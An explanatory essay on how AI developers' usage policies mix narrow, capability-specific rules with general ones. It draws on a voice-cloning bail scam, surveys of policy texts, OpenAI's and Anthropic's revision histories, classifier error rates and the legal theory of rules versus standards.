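# Capability-specific and general usage rules for general-purpose AI models

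## What usage rules are and how they can be narrow or general

Companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can write, speak, program and interpret images for almost any purpose, publish rules on what people may do with them. The main rules may be in a separate document, often called a "usage policy" or "acceptable use policy", or in the terms of service or a model's licence. Capability-specific rules cover a single thing a model can do, such as copying a human voice. General rules, such as a ban on fraud, apply to every model and feature the developer offers. The two kinds of rule often forbid the same act but still differ, as a common telephone scam shows.

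### One phone call under two rules

*'It sounded like my brother'* (Foran, 2026) describes a call that Angie McCaw, who lives in Ontario, received at the end of July 2026. The caller sounded like her brother Mike and described a broken nose and a car accident that was his fault. A second person then came on the line as Mike's lawyer and asked for bail money. McCaw gave a courier $6,000 and later another $6,250 from her line of credit. She called her brother only after the second payment, and he knew nothing about it. Foran reports that the callers are believed, but not confirmed, to have used AI to clone Mike's voice.

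In March 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) described a call in which a scammer uses a clone of a grandson's voice to say he has wrecked the car and landed in jail. Click2Houston's *FBI warns of AI voice-cloning scam that mimics loved ones in distress* (2026) and Arshad's *Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (2026) cover later variants.

Suppose callers of this kind used a voice tool from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Two rules would forbid what they did. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) bar customers from using Prompt-to-Voice, a feature that creates synthetic voices from written prompts, to reproduce anyone's voice "without express consent and all necessary rights". OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to all of the company's services, prohibit "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation".

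The two rules require different proof. Under the voice rule, a reviewer has to establish that the synthetic voice reproduces a real person's and that this person did not agree, whatever the purpose. The fraud rule depends mostly on purpose. The Ninth Circuit's *15.35 Wire Fraud (18 U.S.C. § 1343)*, a model jury instruction from a US federal appeals court, illustrates what proving fraud involves: a scheme to obtain money or property by false pretences, statements capable of influencing a person to part with it, an intent to "deceive and cheat", and the use of an interstate or foreign wire communication. A developer can close an account on much less evidence than a jury would need, but it needs evidence of the same sort. A script in which a man has crashed his car and wants bail money might not be enough by itself, because it might equally come from a radio play.

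The two rules also differ in when someone can intervene. A user breaks the voice rule by making the clone, so a developer that checks for consent can stop the violation before any call is made. Fraud can also be legally complete before money changes hands, since the jury instruction requires neither reliance on the lie nor actual harm, but the evidence tends to come later, with the call, the courier and the complaint. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) lists three points for intervention: prevention or authentication upstream, detection or monitoring in real time, and evaluation of existing content after use. A consent rule suits the upstream point, while a fraud rule mostly has to be enforced at the later two.

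The voice rule and the fraud rule each cover cases that the other misses. The supposed lawyer on the phone with McCaw did not need to sound like any particular person. If the callers had generated that voice too, the consent requirement would not have applied to it, but the fraud rule would have covered both speakers. (The callers would also have broken OpenAI's requirement that customers disclose when speech is AI-generated, but nobody could have known that before the call.) When the FTC launched a public challenge on voice cloning, it warned that others could appropriate voice artists' voices and damage their reputation and income. A consent rule forbids this even when nobody commits fraud, and it still allows patients who have lost their voices to speak as themselves again, a use the FTC also had in mind.

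### What counts as a usage policy

A usage policy is a developer's binding statement of what users may not do with its models. Klyman (2024), in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, collected the policies of 30 developers and found that developers make them binding by including them in either their terms of service or the model's licence. A user who breaks a policy may have their use limited or lose their account. Service terms, such as those for Prompt-to-Voice, are extra contract terms that apply to one product or feature alongside the usage policy.

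A model behaviour policy, by contrast, governs what the model will do. Developers implement it by training the model to refuse certain requests or by filtering its outputs. The two kinds of policy overlap, since refusals are one way to enforce a usage policy, but Klyman notes that behaviour policies are generally broader. Many developers, for example, train their models to be polite but do not forbid users to generate rude text. So a model may refuse a request that the usage policy allows, and a fraudster who has a voice model read out a script breaks the usage policy even if the model complies.

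Model cards are documents that developers publish with a model to describe it, including which uses they intend and which they consider out of scope. They are not enforceable contracts. In an example from Klyman's survey, Microsoft stated in the card for its Phi-2 model that adopting it directly for production tasks without evaluation was out of scope, but released the model under a licence with no use restrictions. A company that ignored the card would therefore not have breached the licence.

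A law comes from a public authority and binds people whether or not they have agreed to anyone's terms. OpenAI states that its rules do not replace legal requirements, and Anthropic makes a similar statement about the requirements for high-risk uses in its *Usage Policy*, which governs the Claude models. Developers still borrow from the law, and all 30 policies in Klyman's survey prohibited content that violates it. Such a provision is a catch-all clause, which forbids things that the policy does not list. Klyman observes that it adapts as the law changes, without being redrafted. It is the obvious defence against unlisted misuse, meaning harmful use that no clause named when it first appeared. But a catch-all clause that refers only to the law does not cover legal harms, and a new harm may well be legal for some time.

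### Scope and exactness

In discussions of usage rules, the words "narrow", "specific", "broad" and "vague" blur two separate properties, scope and exactness. Scope is how many capabilities, products and users a rule covers. Exactness is how little judgement is needed to tell whether someone has broken it. Exactness ranges from bright-line rules, which set a fixed test in advance, to open standards, which use a test such as "harmful" that officials or reviewers interpret case by case.

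Legal theory has long distinguished how general a rule is from how mechanically it can be applied. Kennedy's *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* treats "formal realizability", roughly the degree to which a directive works as a mechanical rule, as its own dimension, and refers separately to rules of different degrees of generality. The same distinction applies to language as a whole. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, a term is vague to the extent that it has borderline cases, and general if it covers many things. "Prime number" is general without being vague, because infinitely many numbers qualify and none is borderline. A term can also be vague without being general. The entry adds that people often use "vague" to mean merely too general, which causes much of the confusion between the two.

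A drafter can therefore make a rule more exact without changing its scope. "Child" is vague in ordinary speech because nobody can say exactly when childhood ends. Anthropic defines a minor as anyone under 18, regardless of jurisdiction, which removes that uncertainty for every product.

All four combinations of scope and exactness occur in published terms.

| | More exact | More open |
|---|---|---|
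| Narrow scope | OpenAI bars customers from using Prompt-to-Voice to reproduce a voice without express consent. | OpenAI requires users of its agent features to provide oversight "appropriate to the task". |
| General scope | Anthropic forbids training an AI model on outputs without its prior authorization. | OpenAI forbids using any of its services "to manipulate or deceive people". |

The difference between the columns is one of degree. Even the voice rule leaves open how close a resemblance must be to count as reproduction. Still, two reviewers would agree far more often on whether a person consented than on whether a user's oversight was appropriate.

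Many arguments for "specific" rules are about how exact a rule is rather than how much it covers. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbids "dangerous or illegal activities" and then gives examples. Google explained in *We're updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* that it was introducing no new policies and no change in enforcement, only simpler language, better categories and "clear examples" of unacceptable conduct. The rules became easier to apply and covered just as much as before. In *Usage policy update*, Anthropic addressed scope by specifying that certain high-risk requirements applied to consumer-facing outputs and not to dealings between businesses, although it presented the change as a clarification.

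The change a critic wants usually shows whether they object to a rule because it is vague or because it is too broad. Someone who complains that nobody knows what "manipulate" means wants a definition, and the rule could still cover every product once the word is defined. A ban on probing computer systems may also affect people who test those systems with the owner's permission. Critics who object to that want an exemption, which a clearer definition would not provide.

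### What a narrow rule can attach to

A rule can be narrow because it applies only to one capability. OpenAI bars customers from using its image and video features to help identify a person. Anthropic sets conditions for models that control certain kinds of hardware without human approval of each action. The hardware includes vehicles in places where people may be present, machinery that could crush someone, and devices that administer drugs. A qualified person must be able to stop such equipment at any time.

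A usage rule can also target a harm, such as phishing or the design of biological weapons. Such a rule is narrow in the harm it covers, but it counts here as general because it applies to every capability that might cause that harm. Its wording can still greatly limit which cases it covers. In 2024 the voice company ElevenLabs prohibited tricking or misleading the company or its users, "especially in an attempt to learn sensitive account information", and Klyman suggests that the clause may have been a response to voice-cloning scams. The clause would hardly fit McCaw's case, in which the callers wanted cash from someone who might never have used the service.

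Other rules apply to a field of use or a kind of user. In areas that include law, medicine, credit and housing, Anthropic requires a qualified person to review the model's recommendations and the user to disclose that AI played a part. ElevenLabs' *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026) requires government bodies to obtain written approval before they use its services at all. Rules about fields and users work best on organisations that have a reputation to protect and, unlike fraudsters, will declare what they are doing.

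The choice among these is especially hard for general-purpose models. A company that makes only a voice synthesiser could write rules about voice that cover most of what its customers might do. A general-purpose model, as Klyman notes, can in principle generate any type of content, and its developer keeps adding features that work together. OpenAI's service terms deal separately with synthetic voices, images and video, code, connections to outside applications, and agents that can make purchases. These five features can be combined in 26 ways. A developer that writes one rule per feature has only five rules, which cover a harmful combination only if it breaks at least one of them.

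A narrow rule may not cover the same fraud carried out by other means. If a scammer sends McCaw written messages instead of phoning, the terms on synthetic voices no longer apply. The text of the messages might pass for fiction, and sending a message through a connected application is ordinary. A general ban on fraud covers this version without any change. It also covers features that did not exist when the developer wrote it. Anthropic, for example, requires uses involving agents to comply with its whole policy. But "no fraud" gives an engineer very little to build, whereas "no cloning without consent" can be turned into a consent check.

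### Classifiers and their errors

A developer with millions of users cannot have a person read every request, so it relies on classifiers for much of the enforcement. These are models that label an input or output as allowed or not, often during the conversation. A conventional classifier learns its categories in training, while a policy-reading classifier receives the written policy when it runs, so the developer can change the categories without retraining it.

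Three figures describe how well a classifier performs, and a made-up example shows how they differ. A voice service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are scams and 9,900 are harmless. Its classifier flags 90 of the scams and 198 of the harmless requests.

- Recall is the share of violations caught: 90 out of 100, or 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items flagged: 198 out of 9,900, or 2%.
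- Precision is the share of flagged items that are violations: 90 out of 288, or about 31%.

More than two thirds of the flagged requests are therefore harmless, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless request in fifty. This share grows as misuse becomes rarer. With 10 scams among the 10,000 requests and the same recall and false positive rate, the classifier would flag 9 scams and about 200 harmless requests, so precision would fall to roughly 4%. A developer that suspended every flagged account would mostly suspend the wrong people. Anthropic warns that a block by its real-time safeguards does not by itself indicate a violation. It offers adjusted access, meaning weaker restrictions for a verified user with a stated purpose, to some people who have good reason to make requests that get blocked, such as security researchers.

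How narrow and general rules compare in practice depends on coverage and enforcement, which definitions cannot settle. A harmful use that no clause named may still be covered by a capability-specific rule, a general rule, or only a catch-all clause, or it may not be covered at all. Even a rule that covers the use is worth little if the developer cannot detect breaches, or can detect them only by blocking many harmless requests. Assessing coverage and enforcement requires knowing what rules developers have published, how many are narrow and how many general, and whether revisions have made them narrower or more general.

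## What published policies say and how they have changed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the developer of the Grok models each publish one usage policy that covers most or all of their products. These policies mix general rules with rules for a single capability, and OpenAI and Google add other narrow rules in the terms for particular products. All four companies forbid many of the same serious harms, but their wording differs greatly. The wording also changes often. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, both put new versions into effect in November 2026.

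### The policies in force in late 2026

OpenAI's policy took effect on November 20, 2026. Its five groups of rules cover protecting people, privacy, young people, people's freedom to decide for themselves, and the training of other models. Most entries are only a few words long. The first group forbids twelve uses, including "illicit activities, goods, or services" and "real money gambling", without explaining either. The policy is therefore general in scope and mostly open to interpretation, though a few entries are more exact, such as the ban on facial recognition databases that include people without their consent.

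OpenAI's usage policy forbids using someone's likeness, including their photorealistic image or voice, without their consent "in ways that ...". Its service terms, updated a week earlier, are stricter for Prompt-to-Voice and for likenesses made with the image and video features. They require consent even if nobody could mistake the result for the real person, so an obvious cartoon of a politician might satisfy the usage policy and still breach the service terms.

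Some other service terms are narrow, exact rules that have little to do with harm. Users may use ChatGPT's side of a voice conversation only for non-commercial purposes and may not distribute it as a separate recording, so a podcaster who publishes even a harmless clip of it breaks the rule. Customers of ChatGPT for Healthcare may not use it to analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.

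OpenAI also reserves the right to withhold access when it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Users can't tell from this clause what to avoid, but it lets OpenAI act against harmful uses that are legal and not named in any rule.

Anthropic's policy is much longer. ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms, captured the current version on October 21, 2026, and recorded its stated effective date as November 12. Anthropic divides the policy into universal prohibitions, requirements for high-risk uses, and additional guidelines for cases such as chatbots and products for children. Each of the fifteen universal prohibitions has a broad heading, such as "Do Not Compromise Children's Safety", followed by examples that begin "This includes". The examples make the rule more precise for the conduct they name, but the list isn't exhaustive,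 so the heading also serves as a catch-all clause for similar conduct.

Anthropic's high-risk requirements set conditions for two kinds of permitted use: recommendations about individuals in eleven areas, from medicine to immigration status, and six kinds of physical action by hardware that a model controls without human approval. If a robot arm could strike a worker, for example, the user must have a qualified person who can stop it, and must make sure that the arm stops or holds a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's service. The arm itself, or a controller independent of the model, must enforce any limits on speed, force and reach. An inspector could test most of these requirements on the machine. Anthropic exempts household devices that stay within the manufacturer's safety limits and could cause nothing worse than discomfort or inconvenience. It also exempts code that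 a qualified person reviews before the equipment runs it.

Anthropic thus keeps capability-specific rules in its main policy. Its *Service Specific Terms* cover topics such as fine-tuning, data retention and beta products, and contain no rules of conduct like OpenAI's on voices and images. For software agents, which can carry out tasks through browsers and other tools, the company has a help article, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy*, with examples of what the general policy rules out, such as flooding crisis helplines with spam or reporting people in bulk through abuse-reporting systems. Anthropic has described the article as supplementary guidance that does not supersede the policy. However, one example seems to go further than the policy. The article rules out using agents to impersonate individuals without their consent, whereas the policy forbids impersonation meant to mislead.

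Google's policy, last modified in December 2024, is the shortest of the four, with twenty entries under four headings. Its rules are general, and many depend on the user's purpose. Four of the five entries on misleading conduct apply only to someone who acts "in order to deceive". Google may also make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms, so deciding how to treat even a clear violation may require judgement. Some product terms contain narrower rules. For example, Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* add to the general policy a ban on using Co-Scientist, a research tool, for plagiarism or academic dishonesty.

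Grok's developer, SpaceXSI, which used the name xAI in its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), has both the most open-ended rule in the four policies and one of the most exact. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, lets people use the service freely if they use it "to be a good human", act safely, comply with the law, do not harm people and respect the company's guardrails. Two reviewers could easily disagree about what a good human would do. But the policy also forbids users to undress or "nudify" real people in images, and to remove watermarks or the hidden data that shows where a file came from. The rule against harming people covers more than a ban on illegal activity, but it gives users less warning of what counts as a violation.

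The table compares four uses on the wording of the policies alone.

| Use | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An honest leaflet for an election candidate | Forbids political campaigning | Allows it | Has no rule against it | Has no rule against it |
| Automatic rejection of a would-be tenant | Requires human review | Requires review by a qualified person, and disclosure | Requires human supervision if the decision materially harms someone's rights | Forbids high-stakes automated decisions |
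| Erotic fiction about invented adults | Has no general ban | Forbids it | Forbids it, with possible exceptions | Has no general ban |
| A copy of a real person's voice | Requires consent if the copy could confuse people, and always for Prompt-to-Voice | Forbids impersonation meant to mislead | Forbids undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive | Forbids deceptive impersonation |

The voice row matters for the voice artists in the FTC's warning. If someone copies an artist's voice and clearly labels the copy, nobody is deceived about who is speaking, but OpenAI's rule for Prompt-to-Voice still protects the artist. Under the other three companies' policies, the artist would have to rely on more general clauses, such as those on privacy, publicity or intellectual property.

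### Two surveys of policy texts

Klyman's survey is still the fullest count of what usage policies contain, although it describes the policies of April 2024. For each of 30 developers, Klyman looked for use restrictions in the terms of service, then in the licence of the developer's best-known model, and then in any separate document that either made binding. Klyman read each policy line by line and added every distinct prohibited use to a common list. On a second pass, Klyman counted a policy as containing a prohibition only if its wording was nearly identical to the entry on the list. The result was a grid of 30 developers and 127 prohibited uses.

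The number of prohibitions varied widely by developer. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of the 127 prohibitions, OpenAI's and Cohere's contained 46 each, and the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, contained 6. Twenty-six policies prohibited misinformation or disinformation, and the same number prohibited harassment. Twenty-one prohibited material that sexually exploits or otherwise harms children, 7 had prohibitions on weapons, and 4 prohibited plagiarism.

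These figures cover only the uses that policies name, and a policy can forbid a use without naming it. Nine policies did not name harm to children, but each of them prohibited illegal content, which includes child sexual abuse material. The coding method also gives higher scores to policies with longer lists. A policy that forbids "fraud" scores one point, while another that separately names scams, phishing and spam scores several and may cover little more. Klyman similarly says that the number of prohibited uses does not by itself determine a policy's strength.

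A long list of prohibited uses does not show that a developer means to enforce it. Developers that release their model weights, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers, prohibited 24.5 uses on average, compared with 20 for those that do not. Klyman suggests several reasons, including that many developers that release weights use standard licences with a ready-made set of restrictions, and that they often cannot enforce their rules against individual users, so adding another prohibition may burden them less.

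Klyman also compared pairs of policies by the share of the 127 entries on which they agreed, meaning that both policies listed the entry or neither did. Short policies almost always look similar on this measure. The American developer Together prohibited 7 uses, and the Technology Innovation Institute prohibited 6. Even with no prohibitions in common, they would have agreed on 114 of the 127 entries, or 90%.

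The results for longer policies are more informative. Anthropic's policy agreed with Meta's on less than 60% of the entries. Anthropic listed 69 uses and Meta 44, so they can have shared at most 31. At least 13 of Meta's prohibitions therefore had no close counterpart in Anthropic's policy, even though it was the longest in the survey. Klyman was concerned that companies such as Amazon, whose cloud service offered models from both developers and several others, would have to enforce substantially different rules for each.

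In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026) more closely compared the terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, as collected in November 2025. They listed every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most comprehensive, then checked the other companies' terms against the list and added any clauses it lacked. They grouped the clauses into fifteen categories drawn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own headings. In their table, Anthropic covered all fifteen, OpenAI thirteen, Google ten, DeepSeek eight and xAI seven. Only four categories appeared in every company's terms: illegal activity, violence and hatred, child safety, and abuse of the platform.

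This table can show a gap where a developer did prohibit the conduct. It gives Google no mark for protecting privacy or computer systems, but Google's December 2024 policy, which was in force at the time, prohibits content that violates others' privacy or facilitates malware, and also prohibits tracking people without their consent. These prohibitions are brief and come under headings that do not match Anthropic's. A comparison built on Anthropic's categories is bound to favour Anthropic. The finding that Google's rules are less detailed is therefore better supported than the finding that they omit whole subjects.

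Davidson and colleagues were particularly interested in researchers, who often have legitimate reasons for doing what the policies forbid. Some of their examples involve vague rules. OpenAI bars using its services to predict whether someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". Davidson and colleagues read this as ruling out work on online warning signs of extremist violence. However, a study of what people post about their plans might be acceptable, depending on what "solely" and "profiling" mean.

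Other rules are clear but broad. Anthropic prohibited building or supporting systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, but much ordinary social science does this. OpenAI's equivalent rule applied only to workplaces and education. Rules against making people believe they are talking to a human create a similar problem for psychologists, whose experiments sometimes require participants not to know they are talking to an AI. These researchers need an exemption, and Davidson and colleagues propose adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to companies' terms, which would permit genuine research under ethical oversight.

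Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not interview any affected researchers, so their examples show possible conflicts with the rules rather than studies that anyone abandoned. Some of the conflicts have since eased. Anthropic's November 2026 policy still restricts systems that recognise emotions, but states that the section does not prohibit aggregated or anonymised analysis, so a study of sentiment in a large set of anonymous posts should now be acceptable. They also worried that companies might not be able to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models as benchmarks for their own. OpenAI now explicitly allows evaluation and benchmarking, as long as nobody uses the results to train a competing model.

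### OpenAI's revisions since 2021

OpenAI began with rules about kinds of application. The first entry in its changelog, from February 2021, clarified that tweet and Instagram post generators were not allowed. The rule was narrow and exact, so anyone reading a description of a proposed product could tell whether it wrote tweets without judging whether the tweets would do harm. But the rule also excluded harmless tweet generators and, as worded, did not apply to a program that produced the same spam for another website.

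In 2021 OpenAI added detailed requirements for individual use cases, information about code generation, and content guidelines. It also kept lists of uses it disallowed and uses it almost always approved. In January 2022 it simplified its separate guidelines for copywriting and article writing, and that June it reorganised the rules by category of application, each with its own requirements. During this period developers submitted their applications to OpenAI and waited for approval.

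On October 25, 2022, OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval and adopted what its changelog calls an "outcomes-based approach". Two weeks later it dropped the requirement to register applications and said it would monitor for violations with automated and manual methods. The changelog includes no reasons for these changes and no definition of "outcomes-based", but the timing suggests that the form of the rules depended on how OpenAI enforced them. Rules about types of product are easy to apply when someone checks every product before launch, but a company that monitors how people use its models afterwards needs rules about harmful conduct in any product.

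According to its changelog, OpenAI then alternated between merging rules and adding detail. In February 2023, it combined its use-case and content policies into one set and gave more specific guidance on high-risk industries. In January 2024, it added guidance for particular services. In October 2025, it introduced a set of policies that applies to all its products.

A changelog can leave out such changes. OpenAI's entry for January 2024 lists only clearer wording and service-specific guidance. Klyman cites a report that OpenAI also deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses that month to make partnerships with militaries easier. By October 2025, OpenAI prohibited national security and intelligence uses unless it had reviewed and approved them, and in November 2026 it extended this requirement to law enforcement.

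OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) describes several of the latest changes as clarifications, but some of them altered the scope of the rules. In 2025, OpenAI required human review for automated "high-stakes decisions" in a fixed list of areas, including housing, employment and migration. The 2026 policy applies to high-stakes actions, which include transactions and submissions as well as decisions, and gives the areas only as examples. If an AI agent files someone's visa application without anyone checking it, the old wording might not have covered this, because the agent makes no decision about the applicant. The new wording does. Users also now have to judge whether an area that OpenAI did not list is similar enough to the listed ones for the rule to apply.

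OpenAI narrowed its rule on professional advice between 2025 and 2026. The 2025 policy prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license", such as legal advice, without a licensed professional's involvement. The 2026 policy applies this prohibition only to people who build or offer AI tools that give others such advice. Someone who asked ChatGPT about a friend's tenancy dispute and passed on the answer could have breached the 2025 rule, but the 2026 rule would not cover them because they are not building or offering a tool. OpenAI also added a rule against stating or implying that the AI itself holds professional credentials.

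The largest addition is a section on training other models. The October 2025 usage policy had no such section, although Klyman found in 2024 that OpenAI prohibited the use of its models to build a competing service. Under the new section, customers may not use OpenAI's models to create training data for a model meant as an alternative to OpenAI's, to score or rank that model's answers for use in its training, or to select training examples for it. They also may not do this work for someone else. The bans on fraud and on manipulating people, which matter to far more users, are still only a few words long.

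### Anthropic's revisions since 2023

Anthropic's policy has also grown more detailed, but it did not start with rules for each type of application. The *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) listed seven groups of prohibited content, prohibited business uses, and extra requirements for businesses that gave consumers legal, medical or financial advice. The June 2024 version extended many of the business rules to everyone and set out seven kinds of high-risk use. *Updates to our Acceptable Use Policy* presented these as "more specific risk levels".

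Anthropic's rules on computer misuse show how a general policy can come to include detailed rules. In June 2024, its policy had two broad entries on the subject under privacy and identity, and covered phishing and malware under fraud. The version that took effect in September 2025 gave computer misuse its own section. Anthropic explained that its models could now act as agents and that this created new risks, including "scaled abuse" and cyberattacks. By November 2026, the section had eight entries, on matters such as tools that intercept communications or attack many systems at once, and an express exemption for authorised security research. The earlier ban on gaining unauthorised access already covered much of this conduct, so the new entries mainly clarify for users what is allowed and what is prohibited.

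Anthropic's rules on politics became narrower. In 2023 the company barred businesses from using its models for political campaigning and lobbying. The June 2024 policy prohibited all users from promoting "a particular political candidate, party, issue or position". Taken literally, this barred a student from asking Claude to help write a letter to a newspaper in favour of a bus lane.

Anthropic later said that it had chosen a blanket ban because the effects of AI-generated content on democratic processes were unknown. Users had told the company that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. From September 2025 Anthropic therefore prohibited only political uses that were deceptive or disruptive, or that involved targeting voters and campaigns. Anthropic's November 2026 policy no longer has a rule against voter targeting as such. A campaign that uses personal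 data to write honest messages to individual voters would now seem to break no political rule, although the privacy and surveillance rules might still apply.

This revision narrowed the rule and made it less precise. Reviewers can usually tell whether a leaflet supports a candidate, but the candidates themselves may disagree about whether it is misleading. OpenAI still prohibits all political campaigning and lobbying, so its reviewers don't have to decide whether campaign material is misleading, but the ban also excludes much legitimate political writing.

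In June 2024, Anthropic's high-risk requirements applied to "integrations" related to subjects such as legal guidance, insurance or housing. In September 2025, Anthropic limited them to consumer-facing uses. The 2026 version instead gives a longer list of particular acts. For housing, these are approving, denying or ranking an application, terminating a tenancy, and starting an eviction or foreclosure. A landlord's program that ranks applicants therefore needs human review, but one that schedules repairs does not. Anthropic also removed the review requirement for some decisions wholly in the individual's favour, such as paying an insurance claim. Automatically published journalism, which counted as high-risk in 2024, is no longer on the list.

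### Whether narrow rules disappeared, moved or multiplied

Over time, OpenAI has largely replaced its narrow rules about types of application with universal ones. For example, its current policy has no rule against tweet generators. If someone used one to cause harm, OpenAI would have to rely on its bans on spam and deceit.

OpenAI introduced its universal policy in October 2025, but its service terms now contain separate restrictions on synthetic voices, images and video, voice conversations and agents. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* lists further terms for advertising, financial services, a payment wallet and business listings, which gives some support to the idea that the narrow rules moved to other documents. However, the number of documents is a poor measure of the number of usage rules. Most of the sixteen sections in the service terms are mainly about matters such as indemnities, software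 licences and responsibility for third-party apps, and only a handful restrict what users may do with a particular capability.

To show that a rule moved, one would need to find it in an earlier usage policy and then in a different, later document. The Prompt-to-Voice rule applies to one feature, so OpenAI more likely wrote it for that feature than transferred it. The clearest transfers went in the opposite direction. OpenAI brought the restrictions on training other models and the principles on national security into the universal policy, and its summary of the November 2026 update describes both as existing rules.

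Anthropic added its rules on hardware to its main policy, which had no counterpart to them in June 2024, so its history does not fit the idea of a move either. Other narrow rules were also additions. Davidson and colleagues found that in November 2025 neither Anthropic nor xAI had terms specifically on non-consensual intimate images of adults. Anthropic's 2026 policy names such images and the tools for making them. This mostly made the rule more exact, since the company's general ban on sexually explicit content already covered many of these images. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026) dates its first capture of xAI's ban on sexualised alterations of real people to July 12, 2026, after Grok users had produced such images in large numbers.

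OpenAI largely replaced its rules about types of application with rules about harmful conduct, but both companies also added rules about particular capabilities and made their general policies more detailed, so neither simple account fits the evidence. Which document a rule appears in depends on the company, and perhaps on who has to agree to it.

When a developer's rules are spread across several documents, it is hard to find out what is allowed. Davidson and colleagues had trouble working out which of Google's terms applied to its Gemini models, and found a rule on professional advice in the company's general terms for developers that was missing from its generative AI policy. Surveys can also miss rules. Klyman generally used one policy per developer, in OpenAI's case the standalone usage policy, so the 46 restrictions Klyman counted would not include any that appeared only in OpenAI's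 service terms.

### Policy texts and practice

A change in wording may not change what a company does. Google presented its December 2024 rewrite as a clarification of language, but one rule became narrower on paper. The earlier text prohibited "making automated decisions" in fields that affect people's rights or well-being, such as employment and housing. The policy now prohibits such decisions only if they have a material detrimental impact on individual rights and no human supervises them. If Google's reviewers had never objected to supervised decisions, the new text only describes what they were already doing. Outsiders cannot check this because, as Klyman found, developers publish very little about how they apply their policies.

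Published policies also leave out some of the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic can each agree on different restrictions with some customers, including government bodies. Readers of the public text cannot tell how many customers have such terms or what most of those terms are.

A company's products can be in tension with its terms. In its service terms, OpenAI states that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating illness. Davidson and colleagues describe these terms as somewhat at odds with ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, when it said that more than 230 million people asked ChatGPT about health and wellness every week. In the same month Anthropic, whose policy treated healthcare as high-risk, announced a version of Claude for healthcare organisations and promoted it for tasks such as reviewing requests for insurers to authorise treatment in advance.

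The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because many health questions do not ask for a diagnosis, and Anthropic's requirements allow medical uses if a qualified person reviews the result. Anthropic now lets insurers approve clinician-ordered care without such a review but still requires one for denials. Insurers' working practices determine whether their staff examine each denial or simply click through the model's recommendations.

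## When a detailed rule is worth writing: the theory of rules and standards

OpenAI has dropped its rule on tweet generators, while Anthropic has written detailed new rules on hardware. Legal scholars have a theory about when such detailed rules are worth writing. They developed it for legislatures and courts, but much of it applies to any organisation that writes rules for many people.

### Content fixed before or after the conduct

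Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone decides what the law requires. Lawmakers make that decision before people act when they write a rule, but leave most of it to whoever judges the conduct afterwards when they write a standard. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule, because a court only has to find out how fast the car was going. If the law instead bans "excessive" speed, the court must also decide what was excessive on that road that day.

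Rules usually cost more to draft than standards, because lawmakers have to study the conduct and settle on a test, even if hardly anyone ever engages in that conduct. Standards cost more when people decide how to act, because they or their lawyers have to predict what a court will decide. Standards also cost more to apply, because the court has to do the analysis that the lawmakers did not.

Drafting costs arise once, whereas the costs of advice and application recur with every case. Rules therefore make more sense for conduct that occurs often. One study of safe speeds can save thousands of arguments in court if the cases are similar. If the cases differ in ways that matter, lawmakers have to work out many answers in advance, most of which may never be needed.

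This fits some of OpenAI's choices well. The speaker's consent matters whenever someone copies a voice, so OpenAI can set that test in advance. The right amount of oversight for a software agent depends on whether it is renaming holiday photographs or buying plane tickets. OpenAI requires oversight "appropriate to the task", which leaves the amount to be decided in each case.

Kaplow also expects rules to influence behaviour more than standards do, as long as people can easily find out how the rules apply. Under a standard, some people will guess what is allowed. A cautious user may abandon a project that the developer would have allowed, while a careless one may go ahead with something forbidden.

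Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes when a decision is made from how detailed it is. A speed limit can be the same everywhere or vary with the road, the weather and the weight of the vehicle, and in both cases drivers know it beforehand. Critics who call rules crude often compare a simple rule with a standard that lets the judge consider everything. Lawmakers could write many of the same considerations into a rule, though the rule would take more work to write. Anthropic did this with its list of housing decisions.

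### A break-even example

As a made-up example, suppose a developer would spend 100 units drafting a rule and 1 unit applying it to each case. A standard would cost 10 to draft and 4 per case, because reviewers have to think harder. The rule costs 90 more to draft but saves 3 on every case, so the two cost the same at 30 cases, and above that the rule is cheaper.

Now suppose that 10% of cases escape the rule's wording and each escape causes a loss of 20. This adds an average of 2 per case, so the rule costs 100 + 3*n* and saves only 1 per case compared with the standard. The threshold rises from 30 cases to 90.

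| Cases | Rule, no escapes | Rule, 10% escape | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 130 | 190 | 130 |
| 60 | 160 | 280 | 250 |
| 90 | 190 | 370 | 370 |
| 120 | 220 | 460 | 490 |

If 15% of cases escaped, the rule would cost as much per case as the standard, and the developer would never recover the extra drafting cost. The developer could also amend the rule to close the 10% gap. If the amendment cost 40, it would pay for itself after 20 more cases, so redrafting makes sense for an evasion that keeps recurring but perhaps not for one that happens once.

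The example's most important omission is that reviewers make mistakes when they apply a standard. A reviewer deciding whether a script is "harmful" will sometimes clear a scam or suspend a novelist. If reviewers go wrong in 5% of cases, also at a loss of 20 each, the standard costs 5 per case and the threshold falls from 90 to 45. If they go wrong in 10% of cases, it returns to 30. Deciding whether a standard would do better than a rule with gaps therefore requires knowing how often reviewers would misapply the standard.

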